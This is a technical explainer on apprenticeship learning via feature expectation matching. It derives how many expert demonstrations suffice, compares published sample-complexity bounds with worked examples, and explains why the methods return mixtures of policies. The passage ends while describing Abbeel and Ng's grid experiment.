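# Apprenticeship learning by feature expectation matching: how many demonstrations it needs, how fast it converges, and why it returns a mixture of policies

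## Feature expectations and why matching them is enough

Apprenticeship learning is the problem of learning a task by watching an expert do it, when nobody has managed to write down what doing it well means. Much of the later literature builds on the formulation in Abbeel and Ng (2004), *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which uses highway driving as its main example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane choice, distance from the kerb and many other factors. Most adults can do this, but hardly any could say how much weight they give each factor, and Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that they could not. Engineers tend to write a rough reward function and adjust it by hand until the behaviour looks right, but a demonstration is usually much easier to get.

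A learner can copy an expert by fitting a function from situations to actions, but on a highway this goes wrong quickly because the traffic is different every time. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city fast. If the robot only learns to turn right at a particular junction, it has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited, whereas if it learns that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan its own route. Feature expectation matching takes the second approach. It measures how much of each relevant quantity the expert accumulates, then plans a policy that accumulates about the same.

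### A decision process with no reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. It has a finite set of states S, a set of actions A, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The start state is drawn from a distribution D. An MDP normally also has a reward function R that assigns a number to each state. Abbeel and Ng remove the reward function and write MDP\R for what remains. The learner can still use the transition probabilities and a planning algorithm that returns an optimal policy for any given reward function.

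A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards from following it, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

What replaces the missing reward is a list of k features. Each state s has a vector φ(s) of k numbers between 0 and 1. In driving, one entry might be 1 if the car has just hit another and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these:

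R*(s) = w*·φ(s), with |w₁| + … + |w_k| ≤ 1 for the entries of w*.

The learner knows φ but not w*. The condition on the weights keeps every reward between −1 and 1, since no feature exceeds 1. Features can depend on the action as well as the state, as they do in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025), which uses the same condition on the weights. This doesn't change the argument. Gammelli and colleagues instead require the Euclidean length of w* to be at most 1. This can still allow rewards above 1, which they meant it to prevent. For example, four features all equal to 1, with weights of ½ each, give a reward of 2. The matching argument holds under either condition.

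The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the reward is linear in the features. This is harmless if the features are rich enough. With one feature per state-action pair, every possible reward is linear, but then k is enormous, and the method is attractive when k is small. One of Abbeel and Ng's test problems is a grid of 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states, and they describe its reward with 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) notes that prespecifying a set of basis vectors shrinks the search but limits its flexibility, and that someone must still choose good features. That paper's inventory problem has three natural features (ordering, holding and sales), but good features for driving are harder to choose.

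### The definition of µ(π)

Follow a policy π from a start state drawn from D and write s₀, s₁, s₂, … for the states it visits. The feature expectations of π are the vector

µ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ],

which has one entry per feature: the expected discounted total of that feature. Each entry lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The value of the policy under weights w follows by substituting the linear reward and pulling w out of the expectation:

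value of π = E[ w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + … ] = w·E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + … ] = w·µ(π).

So the k numbers in µ(π) determine what the policy earns under every reward linear in φ, but they leave out nearly everything else about it. Two policies can choose different actions in thousands of states and still have the same µ, in which case they earn the same under every such reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) defines a more detailed description of a policy, its occupancy measure, as the expected discounted number of times the policy visits each state-action pair. Weighting each pair's feature vector by its occupancy and summing gives µ(π).

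In a small example, the start state has features (0, 0), and three actions each lead to a different absorbing state, which the process never leaves. The three deterministic policies, A, B and C, lead to absorbing states with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) respectively. Policy A collects nothing at step 0 and one unit of the first feature at every later step, so with γ = 0.9 its discounted total for that feature is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9/0.1 = 9. Hence µ(A) = (9, 0), and likewise µ(B) = (0, 9) and µ(C) = (0, 0). The expert picks A and B half the time each, so the expert's vector is µ_E = (4.5, 4.5).

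| Policy | Feature expectations | Value if w = (1, 0) | Value if w = (0, 1) | Value if w = (½, ½) | Value if w = (−½, −½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 0) | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| B | (0, 9) | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert | (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |

### From matched features to matched value

Suppose the learner has found a policy π whose feature expectations lie within Euclidean distance ε of the expert's. Write ‖·‖ for Euclidean length. Then, for every admissible w,

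|w·µ(π) − w·µ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖µ(π) − µ_E‖
≤ 1 · ε = ε.

The first line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the Euclidean length of a vector never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which for w is at most 1. The true w* is one of the admissible vectors, so the learner's policy earns within ε of what the expert earns under the true reward, and the argument doesn't require knowing w*.

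This helps because demonstrations generally do not determine the weights. Gammelli and colleagues point out that w = 0 makes any expert optimal, since every policy then earns nothing. In the three-action example, any w with two equal positive entries makes the expert optimal, and so does the zero vector. More demonstrations would not distinguish among them. Abbeel and Ng accept this and guarantee only the learned policy's performance. For their driving experiment, one of them drove a simulator for two minutes in a "nice" style, avoiding collisions and preferring the right lane. The demonstration's estimated feature expectations were 0.598 for the right lane, 0.203 for the middle lane and 0 for collisions; those of the learned policy were 0.604, 0.229 and 0.0001. (The entries for the three lanes and the two off-road strips sum to about 1, so they can naturally be read as shares of driving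 time.) The weights behind the learned policy looked sensible, negative for collisions and positive for the right lane, but the theory does not guarantee that they will.

Euclidean distance is a slightly stricter test than the conclusion needs. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the value gap is largest when all the weight is on the feature where the two vectors differ most, so the largest possible gap equals the largest difference in any one entry. For example, a policy that chooses A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45 has the vector (4.95, 4.05). Its Euclidean distance from the expert's vector is 0.64, but its value differs from the expert's by at most 0.45. If w = (½, ½), the two values are equal.

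Because the inequality is two-sided, a learner that matches the expert closely also does badly whatever the expert does badly. Abbeel and Ng suggest thinking of the expert as optimal but do not require it. In the table, if w = (1, 0), the expert and a learner that matches it both earn 4.5, while policy A would earn 9. If w = (−½, −½), both earn −4.5, the lowest possible value, and policy C earns more despite doing nothing of interest.

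Another caution is that the true reward may be only roughly linear in the features. If it equals w*·φ(s) plus a leftover term of size at most ρ in every state, the leftover can shift any policy's value by at most ρ/(1−γ) over a whole run. The gap between learner and expert therefore grows from ε to at most ε + 2ρ/(1−γ). Abbeel and Ng describe this as graceful degradation, of the order of ρ. That is correct for a fixed γ, but the order notation leaves out the dependence on the horizon. The extra term is 20ρ at γ = 0.9 and 200ρ at γ = 0.99.

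### Deterministic, stochastic and mixed policies

The expert in the example chooses at random, and a policy can be random in more than one way. A deterministic policy assigns one fixed action to each state. A stationary stochastic policy assigns each state a fixed probability distribution over actions, and the agent draws a new action from it at every step. A mixed policy is a probability distribution over policies. The agent draws one policy at the start of the episode and follows it throughout.

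In Abbeel and Ng's highway simulator, the driver makes ten decisions a second. A mixed policy made of a left-lane driver and a right-lane driver picks one of them at random at the start and follows it for the whole trip, so the car stays in one lane. A stochastic policy that gives each lane probability one half in every state picks again every tenth of a second, so the car weaves between lanes. In the three-action example the two kinds of policy are equivalent, because only the first decision matters.

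Mixing has a simple effect on feature expectations. If a mixed policy draws π₁, …, πₙ with probabilities λ₁, …, λₙ, then

µ(mixture) = λ₁µ(π₁) + … + λₙµ(πₙ).

If πᵢ is drawn, the episode is an ordinary episode of πᵢ with expected totals µ(πᵢ), so averaging over the draw gives the formula. This requires no assumptions about the environment. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses the same averaging rule for problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. The rule depends on drawing the policy once, at the start of the episode. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state generally gives a different vector, because early actions change which states come later.

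### The achievable set

A learner can mix policies to achieve any weighted average of their feature expectation vectors. The achievable set is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. There are finitely many deterministic policies, at most |A|^|S|, so the achievable set is a polytope, a flat-sided solid in k dimensions.

The feature expectation vector of every policy, including every stochastic policy, lies in the polytope formed by the vectors of the deterministic policies. If a stochastic policy's vector lay outside, a plane would separate it from the polytope. A weight vector w perpendicular to that plane would then define a reward under which this policy earned strictly more than every deterministic policy. This is impossible because every reward has at least one optimal deterministic policy.

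Every corner of the polytope comes from a deterministic policy. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, uses the same geometry for planning over a fixed number of steps. In a two-feature example from that paper, the achievable totals are the four corners of a square, (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and the point (1, 2) on its upper edge. Each corner is the single best outcome for some choice of weights. The point (1, 2) can tie for best when the first weight is zero, but no weights make it the single best outcome.

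Reaching any given point also takes only a few deterministic policies, because by Carathéodory's theorem any point of a polytope in k dimensions is a weighted average of at most k + 1 of its corners. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general version in which the state space may be infinite and the process eventually stops under every policy, with a uniform bound on how slowly this happens. A discounted process meets the stopping condition if we treat γ as the probability that it survives each step.

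In the three-action example, the achievable set is a triangle. With the first feature's total as the horizontal coordinate and the second's as the vertical, its corners are (0, 0) for policy C, (9, 0) for policy A and (0, 9) for policy B. µ_E is the midpoint of the side joining A and B. No policy can achieve (9, 9), because the process ends up in one absorbing state and stays there.

The learner has to estimate µ_E, which is (4.5, 4.5), by averaging demonstrations. Each demonstration ends in A's absorbing state or in B's, and so contributes (9, 0) or (0, 9). One remaining question is how many demonstrations the learner needs to get within a given error with a given probability.

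Three corners are easy to list, but the 128 by 128 grid with its four actions has far too many deterministic policies to list, since their number has nearly ten thousand digits. The learner instead approaches the expert's feature expectation vector in rounds, solving one planning problem in each.

The last question is why the method returns a random choice among several policies, and whether a single policy could do the same job. In the triangle, all three corners happen to lie about 6.36 from µ_E, and each misses the expert's value by 4.5 under some admissible reward. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, observed that the existing algorithms all returned mixtures, and considered this a drawback because a stationary policy is simpler to describe and more natural.

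## How many demonstrations suffice to estimate the expert's feature expectations

The learner never observes µ_E directly. It has m demonstrations, which are independent trajectories of the expert from start states drawn from D, and it averages their discounted feature totals. If sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the state at step t of demonstration i, the estimate is

µ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾), with i = 1, …, m and t = 0, 1, 2, …

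The inner sum has expectation µ_E by definition, so the average is unbiased for any m. We still need to bound how far it can fall from µ_E by chance. In the three-action example, suppose six of ten demonstrations end in A's absorbing state and four in B's. Then µ̂_E = (5.4, 3.6), while the true value is (4.5, 4.5). Each entry is off by 0.9, so the Euclidean distance between the two is about 1.27.

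Only independent runs count towards m, the number of demonstrations. The two-minute drive in Abbeel and Ng's simulator contains 1,200 recorded states but counts as one demonstration, because each state depends on the one before it.

### Where to stop a demonstration

The formula sums over infinitely many steps, and nobody demonstrates forever. The usual remedy is to cut every trajectory after H steps. The missing steps can add at most γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1−γ) to any one feature's total. If we set this equal to ε and solve for H, we get

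H = log_γ(ε(1−γ)),

which for γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 is 21.9, so 22 steps. Abbeel and Ng give this formula in a footnote and note that the cut adds at most ε to the error.

This ε adds to the sampling error, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. Features are never negative, so truncated totals are always too low and averaging cannot cancel the shortfall. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, account for this. If truncation introduces an error of ε_H per feature, they subtract 2ε_H from the total error allowed before calculating how many demonstrations are enough. With ε = 1 and the 22-step horizon, the result is negative. Longer demonstrations easily fix this. At γ = 0.9, each halving of the truncation error takes fewer than seven extra steps, and 44 steps bring it below 0.1.

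Random stopping avoids the bias altogether. After each recorded state, the observer ends the demonstration with probability 1−γ. The demonstration reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the undiscounted sum of the recorded features has expectation µ_E. At γ = 0.9 a demonstration lasts ten states on average. Zahavy and colleagues, who take this scheme from Kakade and Langford, note that the totals are bounded only with high probability. The concentration inequality in the next part of the argument requires a bound that always holds. In the three-action example, a run that follows A has a discounted total of exactly 9 for the first feature. Under random stopping, its total is the number of steps after the start, which also averages 9 but is 30 or more in about one run in 24.

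The observer can restore the limit by keeping only the features of the last recorded state and multiplying them by 1/(1−γ). The recording ends at step t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ, so the estimator's expectation is again µ_E. No entry exceeds 1/(1−γ). This estimator is noisier than the full discounted sum because it discards every state but one. The full sum is the average of this estimator over all possible stopping times, and averaging never increases variance.

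### Abbeel and Ng's bound

Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 2 gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for the learner to earn within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof starts with a single feature. Hoeffding's inequality concerns the average of m independent random numbers between 0 and 1. It bounds the probability that this average differs from its expectation by more than τ:

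P(|average − expectation| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mτ²).

One demonstration's total for feature j lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so multiplying it by 1−γ puts it in the required range. Write µ_j and µ̂_j for the j-th entries of µ_E and µ̂_E. Then

P((1−γ)|µ̂_j − µ_j| > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mτ²).

The estimates for all k features have to be accurate at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is off by more than τ/(1−γ) is at most the sum of the probabilities for each feature, which is at most 2k exp(−2mτ²). This holds however the features depend on each other.

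The matching argument works with Euclidean distance. If no entry of a vector exceeds c in absolute value, its Euclidean length is at most √k·c, because the length is the square root of a sum of k squares. To keep the whole error vector within ε/2, Abbeel and Ng therefore limit each entry's error to ε/(2√k), which means τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k). Substituting this gives

2k exp(−2mτ²) = 2k exp(−m ε²(1−γ)²/(2k)) ≤ δ,

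and solving for m gives

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

The other half of ε is left for the algorithm, which stops when the feature expectations µ̃ of its policy are within ε/2 of µ̂_E. By the triangle inequality,

‖µ̃ − µ_E‖ ≤ ‖µ̃ − µ̂_E‖ + ‖µ̂_E − µ_E‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so the learner's value is within ε of the expert's under every admissible w.

For γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 11,983 demonstrations with 10 features and 100,452 with 64. An error of 1 is a tenth of the largest possible total here. The discount factor and ε enter the bound only through the product ε(1−γ), which is the error as a share of that total. At γ = 0.99, an error of 10 is also a tenth of the largest total, so the bounds are the same, but an error of 1 would take a hundred times as many demonstrations. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra demonstrations than increasing accuracy. With 10 features,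 lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the bound from 11,983 to 19,807, whereas halving ε quadruples it.

Zahavy and colleagues restate this result in their Frank–Wolfe paper as m = 2k ln(2k/δ)/ε_m², where ε_m is the error due to sampling alone, but they omit the factor (1−γ). Their proof uses the form of Hoeffding's inequality for numbers between −1 and 1, and discounted totals can be as large as 10 when γ = 0.9. The formula is valid if we multiply both the totals and ε_m by 1−γ. With this rescaling, it gives 47,932 for 10 features and a sampling error of ½. This is four times Abbeel and Ng's number, because the interval from −1 to 1 is twice as long as necessary. Without the rescaling, the formula gives 480, which the proof does not support.

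### Where the factor k comes from

The logarithm in Abbeel and Ng's bound grows very slowly, so almost all the increase in m, the number of demonstrations, from 10 to 64 features comes from the factor of k in front. That factor comes from the conversion to Euclidean distance. With 64 features and ε = 1, each total has to be accurate to within 1/16, in case all 64 errors reach their limit at once. Since m grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, the √k in the conversion becomes k in the bound.

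One might suspect that the union bound is wasteful and that treating the error as a single vector would do better. It does, but only by the logarithm. Let L = 1/(1−γ). Each demonstration's totals lie in a cube of side L, so each entry has variance at most L²/4, and the expected Euclidean error of the average is at most (L/2)√(k/m). Replacing one demonstration moves the average by at most the cube's diagonal divided by m, which is L√k/m. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's to any function that no single sample can change by much. Here it implies that the error exceeds its expectation by more than L√(k ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at most δ. If the two terms together are to stay within ε/2, then

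m ≥ k/(ε(1−γ))² · (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))²

is enough. There is no ln k left. In numbers this is 11,887 demonstrations for 10 features, a saving of less than one per cent, and 76,077 for 64 features, a saving of about a quarter. The factor k is still there because the diagonal of a k-dimensional cube has length √k times its side.

Some feature vectors never get near the far corner of the cube. In Abbeel and Ng's grid world, the agent is in one block of cells at a time, so exactly one of the 64 features is 1. The totals of a demonstration then add up to exactly L, and two demonstrations can differ by at most √2·L in Euclidean distance, however many blocks there are. The same argument with these smaller lengths gives

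m ≥ 4/(ε(1−γ))² · (1 + √ln(1/δ))²,

or 2,983 demonstrations when ε(1−γ) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for 64 features or for 64,000. The general bound of 100,452 allows for 64 features that can all be on together, which never happens in that experiment.

There is a more general way to remove k, which is to stop asking for Euclidean accuracy. The gap in value never exceeds the largest error in any one entry, and Syed and Schapire build their analysis on this. They measure the error of µ̂_E by its largest entry, never pay for the conversion, and arrive at

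m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ), with ε′ at most ε/3,

when truncation, planning and the choice of features introduce no further error.

The division by three accounts for three possible errors of up to ε′ each. Suppose every entry of µ̂_E is within ε′ of the truth. The expert's own vector is achievable, so some policy earns at least the value computed from µ̂_E, minus ε′, under every admissible reward. After finitely many rounds, the learner may fall short of this by up to another ε′. The estimate µ̂_E may also understate what the expert earns by up to ε′. The total shortfall is therefore at most 3ε′.

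Syed and Schapire also let features range from −1 to 1, where Abbeel and Ng use 0 to 1. Doubling the length of the interval quadruples the number of demonstrations required by Hoeffding's inequality, so a quarter as many demonstrations are enough for features between 0 and 1. They require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. Adding a negated copy of each feature allows weights of either sign, and it requires no extra demonstrations because the error in the copy's estimated total is the same size as the error in the original's.

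The following table gives the sufficient number of demonstrations for γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| Bound | k = 10 | k = 64 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, Euclidean error | 11,983 | 100,452 | 2,119,327 |
| Euclidean error, vector inequality | 11,887 | 76,077 | 1,188,696 |
| Syed and Schapire, largest entry, features in [−1, 1] | 10,785 | 14,126 | 19,074 |
| Largest entry, features in [0, 1] | 2,697 | 3,532 | 4,769 |

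Syed and Schapire's published bound has a factor of 18 where Abbeel and Ng's has 2k, where k is the number of features. With 10 features, the larger constant offsets most of the gain from removing k, so Syed and Schapire's bound is only a tenth smaller. With fewer than nine features it is larger than Abbeel and Ng's, and with a thousand it is smaller by a factor of more than a hundred.

### When no policy can produce the estimate

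Syed and Schapire say they believe this part of the analysis also applies to the projection algorithm, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, and they do not claim the smaller number as an advantage of their own algorithm. They give no proof, and their belief is correct only under a condition.

If µ̂_E lies in the achievable set, the projection algorithm gets within ε/2 of it in Euclidean distance, and so within ε/2 in every entry. If every entry of µ̂_E is also within ε/2 of the truth, the value is off by at most ε. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, m ≥ 2/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough to estimate every entry this accurately, which is only 1,199 demonstrations for 10 features and 1,570 for 64.

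The condition holds automatically if the transitions are deterministic and there is a single start state, because a policy could then reproduce any of the expert's trajectories, which makes an average of them achievable. The three-action example is of this kind, and every possible µ̂_E lies on the side of the triangle between A and B. When the environment is random, a demonstration partly reflects luck, and no policy reproduces an unusual run of luck on average. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge this, and their printed proof covers only an achievable µ̂_E. For the other case, they refer to a longer version, which proves convergence to a small ball around µ̂_E that overlaps the achievable set.

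If each of the estimate's k entries is accurate to within η, the estimate can lie as much as √k·η outside the set of achievable feature expectations. For 64 features and η = ⅓ that distance is 2.67, but the algorithm stops only when it gets within ½ of the estimate.

A constructed example shows that this can happen. It has 64 features and γ = 0.9. Half the time the process starts in an absorbing state where every feature is 1. Otherwise it starts in a state where every feature is 0, and the agent either stays there forever or moves to another absorbing state, where the first feature is 1 and the other 63 are 1/9. The expert always stays, so its feature expectations are 5 in every entry. A policy that always moves has feature expectations of 9.5 for the first feature and 5.5 for the rest. The achievable set is the line segment between these two points.

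Suppose that 51% of the demonstrations happen to start in the state where every feature is 1. Every entry of µ̂_E is then 5.1, an error of 0.1, but the nearest point of the segment is 0.53 away, so the algorithm can't get within ½ and never stops. If the share is 49%, the nearest achievable point is µ_E itself, at a distance of 0.8. With 14,126 demonstrations, Syed and Schapire's number for 64 features, the estimate lies more than ½ from the segment with probability about 8%, which exceeds the permitted 5%.

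Replacing the stopping rule with a long run of the algorithm, and accepting the achievable point nearest to µ̂_E, works well enough with 64 features but not with 10,000. With 64 features and the 51% sample, the nearest point is 5.45 in the first entry and 5.05 in the others. If the true reward is minus the first feature, the learner loses 0.45, which is four and a half times the error in µ̂_E but still below 1. For k features, we replace 1/9 by 1/(1+√k), and the nearest point magnifies the error in the first entry by (1+√k)/2. With 10,000 features this factor is 50.5, and Syed and Schapire's formula gives 23,219 demonstrations. The learner then loses more than ε = 1 with probability about 27%. In this construction the number of demonstrations has to grow in proportion to k, so a bound that grows only with ln k cannot hold for the projection algorithm in general.

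This is because the nearest point in Euclidean distance may trade many tiny errors for a larger one in a single feature. Syed and Schapire's own algorithm prevents this trade by comparing policies on their worst feature. Their analysis divides ε into three shares, one of which allows for the possibility that µ̂_E is unattainable.

Abbeel and Ng's larger number of demonstrations doesn't have this problem, provided the stopping rule is chosen carefully. The achievable points form a convex set, so moving from µ̂_E to the nearest achievable point never increases the Euclidean distance to any other point in the set. Since µ_E is in the set and within ε/2 of µ̂_E, the nearest achievable point is also within ε/2 of µ_E. A learner that gets within ε/2 of that point is therefore within ε of the expert, which is the theorem's guarantee. The rule "stop when the distance to µ̂_E is at most ε/2" is less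 safe, because the nearest achievable point may be exactly ε/2 from µ̂_E, and the algorithm might then approach it forever without reaching it. Splitting ε into thirds, as Syed and Schapire do, leaves room to stop but requires 2.25 times as many demonstrations, or 26,962 for 10 features.

### What the number of demonstrations does not depend on

None of these bounds contains the number of states or actions. The learner estimates k averages, and Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of the values being averaged, not on how each value was generated. The bounds give the same m for a grid of 16,384 states and one of 16 million if both have the same number of features and discount factor.

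The number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the complexity of the expert's policy, for the same reason. The expert may behave differently in every state, choose at random or depend on the whole history, and may be bad at the task. A method that copies the expert has to learn what the expert does in each state, and small errors there can build up. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) quantifies this for problems where the goal is the long-run average reward per step. Even if the learner knows the expert's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the long-run share of time spent in each state can have an error on the order of ε times the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the starting state no longer affects where the process is. No fixed number of observations of the expert's choices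 is enough for all mixing times, whereas the number needed to estimate feature averages doesn't depend on the mixing time.

*Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* applies a similar idea to one-step problems, in which a learner sees a question and an expert's correct answer. It assumes that the set of possible reward functions is limited but makes no such assumption about the expert's policy. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of possible reward functions. The method resembles Syed and Schapire's. The paper also shows that fitting the expert's answers by maximum likelihood can fail in this setting.

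The number of states can still affect the work needed to draw each sample, even when it doesn't affect how many samples are needed. For the average-reward problem, Zahavy and colleagues need 18/ε² · ln(2k/δ) samples, which is Syed and Schapire's formula with the discount factor removed. Each sample must be a state drawn from the expert's long-run distribution. When the mixing time is unknown, their method of drawing one takes a number of queries proportional to the number of states times the mixing time.

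More importantly, all of this assumes that the learner already knows the transition probabilities. It then needs the demonstrations only to estimate the expert's feature expectations, and can compute how to match them. Syed and Schapire also sketch the case where the learner must estimate the transitions from the same demonstrations. The sufficient number of demonstrations then has a leading term proportional to |S|³|A|/(8ε³) times a logarithm. For the 128 by 128 grid with four actions and ε = 1, that fraction alone is about 2.2 trillion.

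## How tight the demonstration bounds are, in theory and in experiments

By Abbeel and Ng's theorem, 11,983 demonstrations are enough for a task with 10 features at γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. A better method might need fewer, and a typical task might be much easier than the worst one the theorem covers. A lower bound would rule out better methods by proving that every method fails below a certain number of demonstrations. We need experiments to find out how many a typical task takes.

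### A lower bound from coin flips

In the three-action example, each demonstration shows A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so µ_E = (9p, 9 − 9p). To estimate both entries of µ_E to within ε = 1, the learner has to estimate p to within 1/9.

The share of A among m demonstrations has a standard deviation of at most ½/√m, so halving the typical error takes four times as many demonstrations. No method of using the data avoids this. For example, suppose one expert has p just above 0.611 and another has p just below 0.389, each slightly more than 1/9 away from ½. The best way to tell them apart is to check whether A or B has the majority, and this gives the wrong answer more than 5% of the time until m reaches about 50. The number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε² for smaller ε.

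If the expert may be bad at the task, matching the expert's value is no easier here than estimating p. Suppose the learner chooses A with probability q. The learner earns 9q and the expert 9p if w = (1, 0), and they earn 9 − 9q and 9 − 9p if w = (0, 1). To lose at most 1 under either reward, the learner needs a q within 1/9 of p, which is close enough to tell the two experts apart. So the learner also needs about 50 demonstrations, and for arbitrary experts no method can replace 1/ε² with a smaller power of 1/ε.

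The constants in the upper bound are loose in this example. A learner that copies the observed shares of A and B gets within 1 of the expert under every admissible reward with about 80 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's formula for two features gives 1,753, about 22 times as many. Reserving half of ε for the algorithm accounts for a factor of 4, and converting to Euclidean distance accounts for a factor of 2. The rest comes mostly from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

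In an environment without randomness, the number of features need not matter at all. If there is a single start state and the transitions are deterministic, the learner can pick one of its m demonstrations at random and replay the actions. Its value under the true reward is then the average of the m demonstrated returns, which all lie in an interval of length at most 1/(1−γ). Hoeffding's inequality for this one average gives

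m ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(ε(1−γ))²),

or 150 demonstrations in the setting above, for ten features or a thousand. This guarantee is weaker than Abbeel and Ng's, because it covers one true reward, fixed in advance, while theirs covers all admissible rewards at once. But the learner only ever faces one true reward.

A more refined lower bound depends on how much the expert's return varies. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that learners that do not know the transitions need on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations even if they can practise in the environment, where σ² is the variance of the expert's return. In the three-action example with p = ½ and w = (1, 0), the expert's return is 9 or 0 and its variance is 20.25. With w = (½, ½), every demonstration earns 4.5, so the variance and the lower bound are both zero.

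### Good experts need fewer demonstrations

If the expert is optimal in the three-action example, a single demonstration is enough. The demonstrated action must be optimal, so the learner can always repeat it without losing reward. An expert that uses both A and B can only be optimal if the two have the same reward. Larger tasks take more demonstrations because one trajectory visits only some of the states, but having an optimal expert still reduces the number needed.

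Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, show this for behavioural cloning, the direct copying of the expert's actions. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that at each of H steps the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability at most η in the states the expert visits. The learner then earns at most 2√η·H² less than an arbitrary expert, and at most 4ηH³ less than an optimal one. With H = 10, these bounds guarantee a loss of at most 1 if the error rate is at most 1 in 40,000 for an arbitrary expert, or 1 in 4,000 for an optimal one. For a loss of at most 0.1, the rates are 1 in 4 million and 1 in 40,000.

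This analysis assumes neither known transitions nor a linear reward, but it does assume that a learnable class of deterministic policies contains a close copy of the expert. That assumption fails when the expert alternates between equally good actions. In the three-action example, any deterministic copy disagrees with the expert half the time, so the bound is useless, even though the copy loses no reward when w = (½, ½).

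*Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* avoids this by assuming that the reward, rather than the expert, belongs to a known finite class R of candidates. For its one-step question-answering problems, a number of demonstrations proportional to log|R|/ε is enough if the expert is optimal, and one proportional to log|R|/ε² is enough if it is not. With 1,000 candidates, rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the paper's constants give about 1,550 demonstrations for an optimal expert and about 189,000 for an arbitrary one.

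A small example from the paper shows why maximum likelihood can fail here. Every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. There are two candidate rewards: the true one accepts only 0, and the other accepts both answers. The expert always answers 0, so both candidates fit the data however many demonstrations there are, and a maximum-likelihood policy may answer 1 to any question outside the demonstrations.

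The paper's own learner takes a weighted vote among the candidates, and here it answers 0 because both accept 0. After each demonstration, the learner discards the candidates that reject the expert's answer and doubles the weight of the remaining ones that reject the learner's answer. It can do this without knowing whether its answer was right. If the expert is always correct, each mistake doubles the true candidate's weight, while the total weight never rises above its starting value of |R|. With 1,000 candidates, the learner therefore makes at most nine mistakes, since 2¹⁰ is more than 1,000.

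*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) recovers the faster 1/ε rate for suboptimal experts by letting the learner give two or more answers and counting only the best one. It again assumes a known reward class. The three-action example suggests why extra answers help. A learner that submits both A and B and keeps the better result never does worse than an expert that chooses between them, so it has to learn which actions the expert uses, but not how often it uses them.

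### Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 experiment is an early test of how many demonstrations an easier problem needs. In their 128 by 128 grid, 30% of the agent's actions fail and move it randomly. The discount factor is 0.99 and the start state is uniformly random. The grid is divided into 64 blocks, each with a 10% chance of carrying a reward, whose weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng then rescaled the weights to add up to 1, and they discarded grids with fewer than two rewarded blocks. The expert follows the optimal policy.

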